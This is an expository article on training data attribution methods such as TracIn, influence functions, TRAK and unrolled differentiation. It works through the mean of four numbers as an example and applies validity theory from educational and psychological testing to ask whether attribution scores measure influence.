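# Validating training data attribution scores as measurements of influence

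## What attribution scores are and how they are computed

Training data attribution traces the behaviour of a trained model back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method takes a model, its training data and one output, and gives each training example an attribution score for its effect on that output. People use the scores to find mislabelled examples, to choose data for the next training run, and to work out why a model produced something its developers did not want. The idea comes from statistics, where R. D. Cook and others in the 1970s studied how much a fitted regression changes when one data point is removed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion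 parameters. The scores have a sign and a size, which makes them easy to treat as measurements.

### Training, queries and behaviour measures

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. A simple image classifier may have a few thousand parameters, and a large language model has billions. The training set is a list of n examples, $z_1, \dots, z_n$, such as labelled photographs or passages of text. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example z. For a language model that learns to answer prompts, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses the mean cross-entropy of the answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each word-piece of the correct answer, averaged over the word-pieces. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training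 set small.

The search uses the gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$, a list with one entry per parameter, where each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients, multiplies the average by a small number η called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. A random number generator sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. A single number, the seed, fixes both, so two runs on the same data with different seeds end in different models.

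Attribution begins with a query, the input (usually a test example) on which someone wants to explain the model's behaviour. The behaviour measure, $f(\theta)$, is one number computed from the model at the query. It can be the loss, a logit (the raw score a classifier computes before it turns scores into probabilities), or a margin such as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. A helpful training example lowers a loss and raises a margin, so an attribution score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to.

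### The leave-one-out effect

Train the model on all n examples and read off f. Delete example $z_m$, train again in the same way, and read off f again. The leave-one-out effect is the difference:

$$f(\theta_{-m}) - f(\theta),$$

where $\theta_{-m}$ stands for the parameters that training reaches without $z_m$. When f is a loss, a positive effect means that removal made the loss worse, so the example was helping. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the effect with this sign. Others subtract in the opposite order, and their numbers need a change of sign before any comparison.

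A single leave-one-out effect is not hard to compute, but computing the effect of each of n training examples takes n retrainings. The same n models can then be used for every query. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *dattri*, a software library for attribution, using a set of 5,000 handwritten digits. They trained 5,000 copies of a linear classifier with 7,840 parameters and 5,000 copies of a neural network with about 110,000. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, and a fast classifier for it trains in three to five minutes on one high-end chip. Leaving out each image once would take three to six months on that chip. For a language model that takes weeks to train on billions of documents, this approach is impractical. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect, or something close to it, from a handful of training runs.

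### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The simplest estimate follows from a single training step. Suppose step t uses example $z_m$ alone. The parameters move by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z_m,\theta_t)$, and to a first approximation the loss on the query $z_q$ falls by

$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t).$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the model on $z_m$ also improves it on the query.

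Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built the method TracIn on this observation. In its ideal form, the score of $z_m$ is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used $z_m$. When training takes one example at a time, these totals add up, over the whole training set, to exactly the fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. Computing them means replaying every step, so the practical version, TracInCP, makes do with k saved checkpoints:

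$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_q,\theta_i).$$

As in the sign convention above, a positive score means that the example lowered the query's loss. The method needs the checkpoints, the learning rates, and one gradient per example per checkpoint.

Garima and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images on a small digit classifier, and found a correlation of 0.978. The approximation that uses checkpoints is less reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on only a few checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoint also matters. Scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because late in training the loss is nearly flat and its gradients are small.

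Two shortcuts simplify the calculation further. Grad-Dot uses only the final checkpoint. Grad-Cos also divides by the lengths of the two gradients, giving the cosine of the angle between them. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses cosines at several checkpoints so that long answers do not dominate through the size of their gradients. Deng and colleagues point out that cosine scores can't be used for a common check for mislabelled examples, which scores each example's influence on itself, because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1.

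The dot product is symmetric, so the procedure also works in reverse. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model slightly towards the output in question and another slightly away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much their losses differ between the two copies.

TracIn measures something different from the leave-one-out effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the older methods as estimating the effect of changing the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks how the model changes during training. If a model learns something from an example early in training that it would have learned anyway from hundreds of later examples, that example can have a high TracIn score and a leave-one-out effect close to zero.

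### Influence functions

The influence function is meant to estimate the leave-one-out effect directly. It replaces the deletion of an example with a tiny change in the example's weight, whose effect can be calculated without retraining. Koh and Liang derive it in a few lines.

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. Give $z_m$ a little extra weight ε, so that the new optimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimises $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z_m,\theta)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

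$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

Write Δ for the shift $\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta$ and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the training loss curves around $\hat\theta$. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$, expanding around $\hat\theta$ and ignoring products of small quantities leaves

$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta)\approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta).$$

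Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting one amounts to setting ε = −1/n. Multiplying by the gradient of the behaviour measure turns the shift in parameters into a shift in behaviour:

$$f(\theta_{-m})-f(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta).$$

Many papers leave out the 1/n, which changes no ranking.

The formula differs from Grad-Dot by the factor $H^{-1}$, which increases the influence of an example whose gradient points along a direction of low curvature, where changing the parameters raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. Koh and Liang use a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s to show the effect of omitting this factor. Because pixel values are never negative, the plain gradient product makes every training 7 look helpful to a test 7 and every training 1 look harmful. With the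 Hessian included, many of the harmful images are 7s drawn in a way that misleads the model about the test image.

The derivation assumes that training found a unique minimum with upward curvature in every direction, a condition that large neural networks rarely meet. In practice, people use the final parameters of one training run instead of that minimum. They also replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, an approximation with no negative curvature, and add a constant λ, called damping, to its diagonal so that it can be inverted. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the resulting formula, with $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$.

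The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a small model with a million parameters, that is a trillion entries and a billion billion operations. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. They solve for $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once per query, using an iterative procedure that only multiplies H by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. The procedure can still take thousands of iterations on a large network. Grosse and colleagues removed most of that computation with EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer from pairs of much smaller matrices that are easy to invert.

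Computing the scores also requires the gradient of every candidate training example. Grosse and colleagues reused each of these gradients for dozens of queries, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining text. The rest may well contain a sequence more influential than any they reported.

### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, attack the cost by shrinking the gradients first. Their method has five steps.

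1. Near its final parameters, replace the network by a linear approximation. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, whose input features for each example are the gradient of that example's margin.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix that squeezes its p entries down to a much smaller number k. A classical result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that dot products between gradients survive this with little distortion, with high probability.
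3. Apply the known formula for dropping one example from a logistic regression.
4. Repeat for M models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, on the grounds that a query usually depends on few training examples.

For a single model, the score of $z_m$ before the last two steps is

$$\phi_q^{\top}\left(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_m\,(1-p_m),$$

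where $\phi_q$ and $\phi_m$ are the shortened gradients of the query and the training example, Φ stacks the shortened gradients of the whole training set, and $p_m$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of $z_m$. The only matrix to invert has k rows and k columns. The factor $1-p_m$ all but silences the examples that the model already gets right with confidence. It is there because the gradient of the usual classification loss equals the gradient of the margin times $-(1-p_m)$, so TRAK is a close relative of the influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Its sign is the other one, output with the example minus output without it.

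TRAK needs M trained models and one gradient per example from each. If the shortened gradients are saved to disk, a new query takes little compute.

### Unrolled differentiation

Influence functions look only at where training ended. Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of an example through the run. Give $z_m$ the weight 1 + ε in every step that uses it, and differentiate the final parameters with respect to ε. A step k that includes $z_m$ pushes the parameters a little, and each later step j multiplies that push by the matrix $J_j = I-\eta_j H_j$, where I is the identity matrix and $H_j$ the Hessian on that step's batch. Directions of high curvature forget the push quickly and flat ones preserve it. With batches of size B and a run of T steps, the estimated effect of removal is

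$$\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\sum_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k),$$

where $\delta_k$ counts how often $z_m$ appears in batch k. If every J were the identity, the formula would be almost TracIn, except that TracIn takes the query's gradient at each step along the way and this takes it at the end.

This formula doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it accounts for learning rates, the order of the data and successive stages of training. Memory limits its use, because the calculation works backwards through the whole run and needs the parameters at every step. In 2024, the largest model for which Bae and colleagues knew of an exact calculation had 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each. With C checkpoints, it takes about C times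 as much computation as an influence function, and it needed six checkpoints in their experiments. With a single segment of K steps and a learning rate of η, SOURCE behaves much like an influence function with damping λ = 1/(ηK). For a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ is 0.1. Damping, which people otherwise tune by hand, can therefore be interpreted as a measure of how briefly the model trained.

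*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly for large models. It stores a few states of the training run and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. One query takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes for the CIFAR-10 classifier. For a single query, that was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. With enough queries, MAGIC becomes slower than both, because it repeats the backward pass for each query, while the time the other two need hardly grows. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes needed. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can handle a weighted mixture of queries, and a few well-chosen mixtures are enough to reconstruct approximate scores for many more queries than there were passes.

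Computing influence exactly requires a fixed seed and smooth training. MAGIC fixes the seed, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that when the initial weights and data order are fixed, the output depends only on the data weights, so an example's influence on that particular run is well defined. Training is smooth if a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes must be altered to meet this condition. Even an exact derivative describes only an infinitesimal change in weight, so estimating the effect of removing an example entirely still requires linear extrapolation.

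*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library that includes both MAGIC and SOURCE, recommends the method closest to full unrolling that the user's compute allows. Someone who has only the final parameters of an open model such as Llama or Qwen cannot unroll its pretraining, however much compute they have, but can unroll a fine-tuning run of their own.

### Fitting scores to retrained models

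The remaining family uses no gradients of the model at all. Draw m random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, train a model on each, and record the behaviour measure $f_j$ every time. Then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from a list of n ones and zeros marking which examples were in the subset:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\beta^{\top}\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f_j\right)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1.$$

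The last term penalises the total size of the weights β and pushes most of them to zero. This λ is unrelated to damping. An example's score is its fitted weight, called a datamodel weight. It estimates how much the output changes when the example is present, so it too has the opposite sign. Shapley values, which average an example's contribution over subsets of every size, require the same kind of repeated retraining.

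The method measures actual retrained models, whatever their architecture. But it must find a weight for every training example, which Park and colleagues estimate requires tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. They report that on two standard tasks, one with images and one with text, TRAK predicts the outputs of retrained models about as well in between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing time.

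### A worked example: the mean of four numbers

Let the training set be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the model be a single parameter θ with loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so training gives $\hat\theta=4$. The behaviour measure is θ itself. Training without the 10 gives 2, so the exact leave-one-out effect of the 10 is 2 − 4 = −2.

For the influence function, the gradient of the loss at $z=10$ is $\hat\theta-z=4-10=-6$. The Hessian is 1, the gradient of the behaviour measure is 1, and n is 4, so the estimate is −6/4 = −1.5.

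| Number removed | New mean | Exact effect | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

Removing z from n numbers moves their mean by $(\hat\theta-z)/(n-1)$, while the influence function estimates the change as $(\hat\theta-z)/n$. The exact effect is therefore n/(n−1) times the estimate, or 4/3 here, where n = 4. Since this factor is the same for every number, the estimates rank the numbers' effects correctly, but each estimate is a quarter too small in magnitude. With 50,000 numbers, the error would be 0.002 per cent.

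The factor comes from the product of ε and Δ, which the derivation dropped. Deleting an example removes its share of the curvature as well as its pull on the parameters, and the product accounts for the lost curvature. Keeping it gives $(1+\varepsilon)\Delta=-\varepsilon(\hat\theta-z)$, so Δ is exactly −2 when ε = −1/4. The logistic regression formula that TRAK starts from has a similar correction in its denominator, which Park and colleagues dropped after finding that it made little difference. In models with more than one parameter, though, the correction varies from example to example and is largest for outliers, so omitting it can also change the rankings.

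The clean result also depends on the choice of behaviour measure. Suppose the measure is the loss on a query, the number 3. Removing the 10 moves the mean from 4 to 2, but the loss is ½ at both values. The query's gradient at the original mean is 4 − 3 = 1, so the influence function again gives −1.5. It ranks the 10 as by far the most harmful of the four numbers for this query and predicts that removing it would lower the loss to −1, which is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative.

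The mistake is easy to catch with four numbers, but for a neural network the true value is usually unknown. Where researchers have computed it, the scale of the scores has sometimes been far off. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them beside the real losses, because the predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. Even the rankings are in dispute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a search formula that matches keywords and doesn't use the model at all, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Reading a score as a measurement of influence therefore requires evidence beyond the formula that produced it.

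## What validity means for an attribution score

People who build school and psychological tests have dealt with this problem for decades. Anyone can check that a teacher added up the marks on an arithmetic test correctly, but that doesn't show that the total measures skill at arithmetic, which testers call a question of validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook from three American professional associations, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of scores for a given use. A test is therefore valid only for particular interpretations and uses. The same mathematics test can show that a pupil has mastered the curriculum but predict poorly how the pupil will do at university, so each interpretation needs its own evidence.

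### From a correlation to an argument

For a long time validity meant a correlation. In the usual study, as Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the investigator gives a test, obtains a separate measure of the outcome of interest for the same people (the criterion), and correlates the two. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks, for example, cares only whether the scores predict something useful. Many checks of attribution methods follow the same pattern, with retrained models as the criterion.

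This works as long as everyone accepts the criterion, but Cronbach and Meehl describe a case where nobody should. Suppose psychologists want to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and they use a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist remembers one patient as easy-going but rates the patient as rigid, partly for leaning over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so a low correlation between the test and the ratings would not show which is at fault.

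When no criterion is good enough, Cronbach and Meehl propose construct validation. A construct is the attribute that supposedly lies behind the scores, such as anxiety. A theory of the construct predicts what the scores should and shouldn't correlate with, and any of these predictions can fail. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is sufficient evidence if the test is only meant to predict sweating. If it is meant to measure proneness to anxiety, more evidence is needed, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale supports the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against the ambition interpretation.

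If "influence" means only the leave-one-out effect, defined by deleting an example, retraining and measuring the difference, then a correlation with retraining would be enough to validate an attribution score. But most people who use the scores mean more than that. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a theorist of hunger won't accept "hours since the last meal" as a full definition, since it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. The leave-one-out effect is similarly incomplete. If two identical documents taught a model some fact, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both effects are close to zero, but few people would conclude that neither document had any influence. Retraining also has other flaws as a criterion.

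People can also come to trust a measure more than the criterion they first used to validate it. They first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but came to trust thermometers more because their readings were more regular and physics explained them. Something similar could happen in attribution, where an exact derivative for a fixed seed may be more repeatable than the difference between two noisy retrainings. Trusting the derivative more would still require a theory that connects it to what people want to know.

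Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), restates an account from a 1989 handbook chapter that treats correlations with a criterion and checks of a test's content as evidence about the meaning of the scores, rather than as separate kinds of validity. Messick also includes the social consequences of using the scores in validity, which other theorists dispute. The theory is not restricted to people who sit tests, because "score" also covers measures of groups, institutions and objects, such as a school's dropout rate.

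An account this broad gives little guidance on where to begin. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, makes the job more manageable by having whoever proposes an interpretation first write it out as an argument, with each inference from the raw performance to the conclusion and the assumptions behind it. Validation then means checking whether the argument is coherent and complete and its assumptions are plausible.

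### Five sources of evidence

The 2014 edition of the *Standards* lists five sources of evidence. The middle column below gives a typical question about a school test, and the last column gives the equivalent question for attribution.

| Evidence based on | School test | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the curriculum? | Do the query and the behaviour measure represent the behaviour at issue? |
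| Response processes | Do pupils reason, or follow a memorised recipe? | Does the calculation follow the way training used the example? |
| Internal structure | Do the questions hang together as the theory predicts? | If scores are supposed to add up, does a group's total match the group's effect? |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores predict later marks and agree with other tests of the same skill? | Do scores agree with retraining and with other methods, and not merely with gradient size or shared keywords? |
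| Consequences | Do pupils benefit from placement by score? | Does deleting or buying data by score achieve what the user wanted? |

Not every interpretation needs all five kinds of evidence, but strong evidence for one part of an interpretation doesn't make up for a lack of evidence for another. Evidence about response processes is easier to get for attribution than for psychological tests. Psychologists have to ask pupils to think aloud, but anyone can read the code that computes an attribution score.

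The 2014 edition was still current in September 2026, according to *Testing Standards*, a web page of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the three associations. A revision is under way. *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), a press release from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), names the committee in charge. In 2026, AERA and NCME held joint sessions to present the proposed changes and hear members' concerns.

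### Measuring too little and measuring something else

Messick names two threats to any interpretation of scores. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of what it is supposed to capture, as when a test of anxiety records only heart rate. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also depend on something else, as when difficult wording on a science test lowers the scores of poor readers. Most measures have both problems.

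Attribution methods can miss much of the training data's influence. Grad-Dot misses any effect an example had before the final checkpoint. Even the leave-one-out effect misses the joint effect of two identical documents. An attribution run on a fine-tuned model covers only the fine-tuning examples, not the far larger pretraining set, which may be the source of the behaviour.

Irrelevant variance, in Messick's sense, is *reliable*, which makes it harder to notice. Repeating a measurement reveals random noise, but not a systematic distortion that is the same every time. Analyzing the formula for a score can sometimes reveal such a distortion. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies that measured empathy by how well a judge, after a short observation, could predict another person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceives people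 in general, so they were not evidence of an ability to read the particular person.

The gradient product can be analyzed the same way, as the product of the query's gradient length, the training example's gradient length, and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For one query, a training example with gradient length 10 and cosine 0.1 scores twice as high as one with gradient length 1 and cosine 0.5, although the second example's gradient is much better aligned with the query's. Because an example's gradient length affects its score for every query, a document with a very long gradient can rank near the top or bottom for many largely unrelated queries.

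It is less clear that the effect of gradient length on the score is an error, because a long gradient does move the parameters further in a training step, so some of its contribution belongs in the score. Messick admits that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American curriculum standards call mathematical power. Similarly, a document that taught a model to answer in short numbered steps influenced the form of an answer but perhaps none of its facts. Whether that influence should count depends on what the person asking wants explained, and this has to be decided before the score is validated.

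### Validity as a causal relation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), give a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They object that the mainstream theory is about meaning and correlation when it should be about what exists and what causes what. On their account, validity is a fact about the test that doesn't depend on what evidence anyone has collected.

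For attribution, the condition that the attribute exists means that a document must have a single, definite influence on an answer. It does once someone has fixed the behaviour measure, the intervention on the document and the training process, even if nobody ever computes the value. Without these choices, the document may have several different influences, so TracIn and the leave-one-out effect can disagree about an example without either being wrong.

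The causal condition is more awkward because a leave-one-out effect compares the actual training run with one that never took place, and a run that never took place can't cause anything. One reasonable repair is to treat the attribute as a property of the actual run, the sensitivity of the final model to the document's weight. That sensitivity and the score then depend on the same gradients and curvature. In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, adding a second 10 shrinks the effect of removing one 10 on the mean from −2 to −1.2. The influence function's estimate shrinks too, from −1.5 to −0.96.

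BM25, the keyword formula, fails this condition. A different learning rate or data order can change how much a document affects the model, but it doesn't change the document's BM25 score. The score may still predict influence rather well, since documents that share words with a query are often the ones that matter. That would make it a valid predictor on the old criterion view, but on the causal view it doesn't measure influence at all. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants a shortlist of documents to read, but it should matter to someone who wants to explain why the model answered as it did.

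The causal definition is useful for ruling measures out, but it gives no way to find out whether a score meets the condition. For that, researchers still have to collect the kinds of evidence described in the *Standards*.

### Construct validity in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary to machine learning. They assess a measurement's reliability and seven aspects of its construct validity: face, content, convergent, discriminant, predictive, hypothesis and consequential validity. Their example of poor reliability is a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teaching quality one year and 96 the next. Face validity, whether the results look plausible, is the weakest of the seven on its own. A list of top-scoring documents has face validity if they look related to the query, but a keyword search can produce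 such a list without measuring influence.

Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with other measures of the same thing, called convergent validity, gives "a false sense of security" when those measures are poorly validated. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, and the agreement would hide the difference between arrests and crimes. When TRAK and the influence function agree, the agreement may likewise come from the approximations they share.

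More recent work adds tests that attribution researchers could borrow. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studied seven language models as judges of whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and change it when an edit alters what the text claims. The second test is needed because a judge that never changed its verdict would pass the first. With thresholds set so that verdicts stayed the same after about 95 per cent of the harmless edits, the verdicts changed after only 32 per cent of the edits that should have changed them.

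An attribution score needs both properties too. Testing for them would be harder, because human annotators can tell whether an edit changed a claim, but finding out whether an edit changed a document's effect on a model requires retraining the model.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) deals with job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. A candidate who pastes in the question and submits the reply may pass, and the score then measures the assistant. The paper proposes measuring in advance how often the strongest low-effort strategy succeeds on each question. If that strategy succeeds with probability c and the candidate with probability P, the question retains only a fraction 1 − c/P of the information it would otherwise give about the candidate. With c at 0.6 and P at 0.8, that is a quarter. The same precaution applies to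 attribution, although the formula belongs to a particular model of test-taking and doesn't carry over as it stands. If keyword search already does well on an attribution benchmark, a high score there is weak evidence that a method has measured influence.

### A chain of inferences for one claim

Suppose a language model gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, and an influence function ranks one forum post far above every other document it scored. The developer concludes: "This document made the model give this answer." Kane wrote about tests that people take, so the following adaptation to attribution isn't Kane's own. Peh and colleagues summarise the chain as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For the developer's sentence, these become four claims:

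1. Scoring: the number is a good estimate of how much the loss on this answer would have risen if the same training run had left out the post.
2. Generalisation: other training runs on the same data would show a similar effect.
3. Extrapolation: evidence that researchers gathered on models small enough to retrain also holds for this model.
4. Decision: the score is a good enough reason to act, for example by deleting the post.

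**Scoring.** The most direct evidence comes from retraining a small model without the example, using the same seed, and comparing the resulting change with the score. Checks that need less compute also help, such as whether the iterative solver converged and whether a different damping value reorders the list. The scoring step fails if the sign is reversed or if the change is too large for a linear estimate, as it was when the 10 was removed from the four numbers and the query was 3.

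The choice of behaviour measure can also make the score invalid. If the answer is twenty word-pieces long and only one of them contains the year, the average loss mostly reflects the phrasing, so the post may score highly because it is written in the same style. Measuring the loss on the year alone would be closer to what the developer wants to know.

Even a perfect score would not be enough to support the developer's sentence. If training without the post raised the loss on the wrong year from 0.10 to 0.11, the probability of that year would fall from 90.5 to 89.6 per cent, and the model would almost always give the same answer as before. The score supports the claim that the document made the answer slightly more likely. To say that the document made the model give the answer, the developer needs evidence that the model would have answered differently without it. Kane's procedure is good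 at exposing unstated inferences like this one, from a change in loss to a change in the answer.

**Generalisation.** If the claim is only about this one model, its seed is part of the specification and the developer can skip this step. A developer who plans to train a replacement can't. The evidence is a set of runs with different seeds, with the same documents scored in each. Peh and colleagues describe a standard way to summarise such data, generalisability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source. With documents in place of test-takers and seeds in place of test questions, the simplest version is

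$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_{ds}^2/n_s},$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between documents in their long-run average scores, $\sigma_{ds}^2$ is the variance that arises because different seeds favour different documents, and $n_s$ is the number of runs in the average. If the seed variance is four times the document variance, a single run gives a coefficient of 0.2, and it takes sixteen runs to reach 0.8. Peh and colleagues note that in tests of practical performance the corresponding term is large, so that people's marks depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get.

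This step would fail if the coefficient were low, because the forum post might top the list in one run and be missing from it in the next. A high coefficient doesn't prove much by itself, since BM25 has a coefficient of exactly 1 just because its scores don't depend on the seed.

The 5,000 retrainings that dattri's developers ran for each of two small digit classifiers are direct evidence about those classifiers. Applying the results to the bridge answer means extrapolating to a model perhaps a million times larger, trained on text. Employment testers face a similar problem when they use a test in a new workplace. For years they thought every employer needed a fresh study, because the correlations between test scores and job performance varied so much. Then meta-analyses showed that in some fields much of the variation came from small samples and unreliable measures of performance. That conclusion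 rested on many comparable studies, which attribution would also need.

Scores validated on small models are more likely to be valid for the real model if their agreement with retraining holds steady as model size increases. Retraining on fine-tuning runs of the real model, where compute allows, would add useful evidence. The inference from small models to the real one would fail if agreement fell as models grew. It would also be doubtful if researchers had validated the method on a training recipe altered to make it smooth, while the real model used the ordinary recipe.

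An accurate score can still lead to a bad decision. The *Standards* discuss a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. Even if the test predicts very well who will cope with kindergarten, the policy may be a mistake, because the children with low scores might gain the most from attending. The developer's policy of deleting top-scoring documents also needs its own test. The developer should delete those documents, retrain or fine-tune the model where possible, and check whether it now gives the right year. The result should be compared with the effect of deleting the same number of documents chosen by keyword search. If other pages repeat the wrong year, deleting the post may change nothing, even if its score is accurate.

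According to the *Standards*, the test's developers must show that it measures readiness, and the school district must show that its admissions policy benefits children. Likewise, whoever publishes an attribution method must provide evidence for the interpretation they recommend, and a company that deletes data or pays authors based on the scores must itself justify that use.

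## Defining the influence to be measured

To check whether a score is accurate, a researcher needs a true value to compare it with, and that value depends on which of many definitions of influence the researcher chooses. In the earlier example, where a model learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, deleting the 10 and retraining changes the parameter by −2 but the loss on the query 3 by 0. Retraining with the 10 at half its weight changes the parameter by −0.86. Training the finished model for one gradient step on only 1, 2 and 3, at a learning rate of 0.1, changes the parameter by −0.2. All four numbers are exact effects of the 10, each under a different definition of "effect".

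### Three choices that fix a true value

The definitions differ in three respects, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, combine into what they call a specification. It consists of a behaviour measure f, an intervention on the example, and a training process that turns the intervention into a new model. Given all three, the influence of $z_m$ is

$$\mathbb E\left[f(\theta_m^{\text{cf}})-f(\theta)\right],$$

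where θ is the model trained on all the data, $\theta_m^{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual model that results from the intervention, and the expectation averages over any randomness in training. When the intervention is removal, this is the output without the example minus the output with it.

Without all three, a score has no single true value to match, as the 10 shows. Few papers on attribution methods state all three, but every method implies them. Li and colleagues worked them out for each family in the table below except Shapley values.

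| Method | Behaviour measure | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output at the query | Add a term that raises the output on the example, whatever its label | One gradient step on the last layer |
| Grad-Dot | Query loss | Give the example extra weight | One gradient step from the finished model |
| TracIn | Query loss | Give the example extra weight | The steps of the actual run, added up |
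| Influence function | Query loss | Change the example's weight by a tiny amount | Re-optimise near the finished model |
| Leave-one-out | Any | Remove the example | Retrain |
| Shapley value | Any | Remove the example from training sets of every size | Retrain on each set |

Query loss is the usual default, but the gradient methods work with any differentiable measure. A score can also exactly measure a specified effect that hardly anyone would want to know. For example, feature similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of the query and the example, is exactly proportional to the effect of one artificial training step that ignores the example's label.

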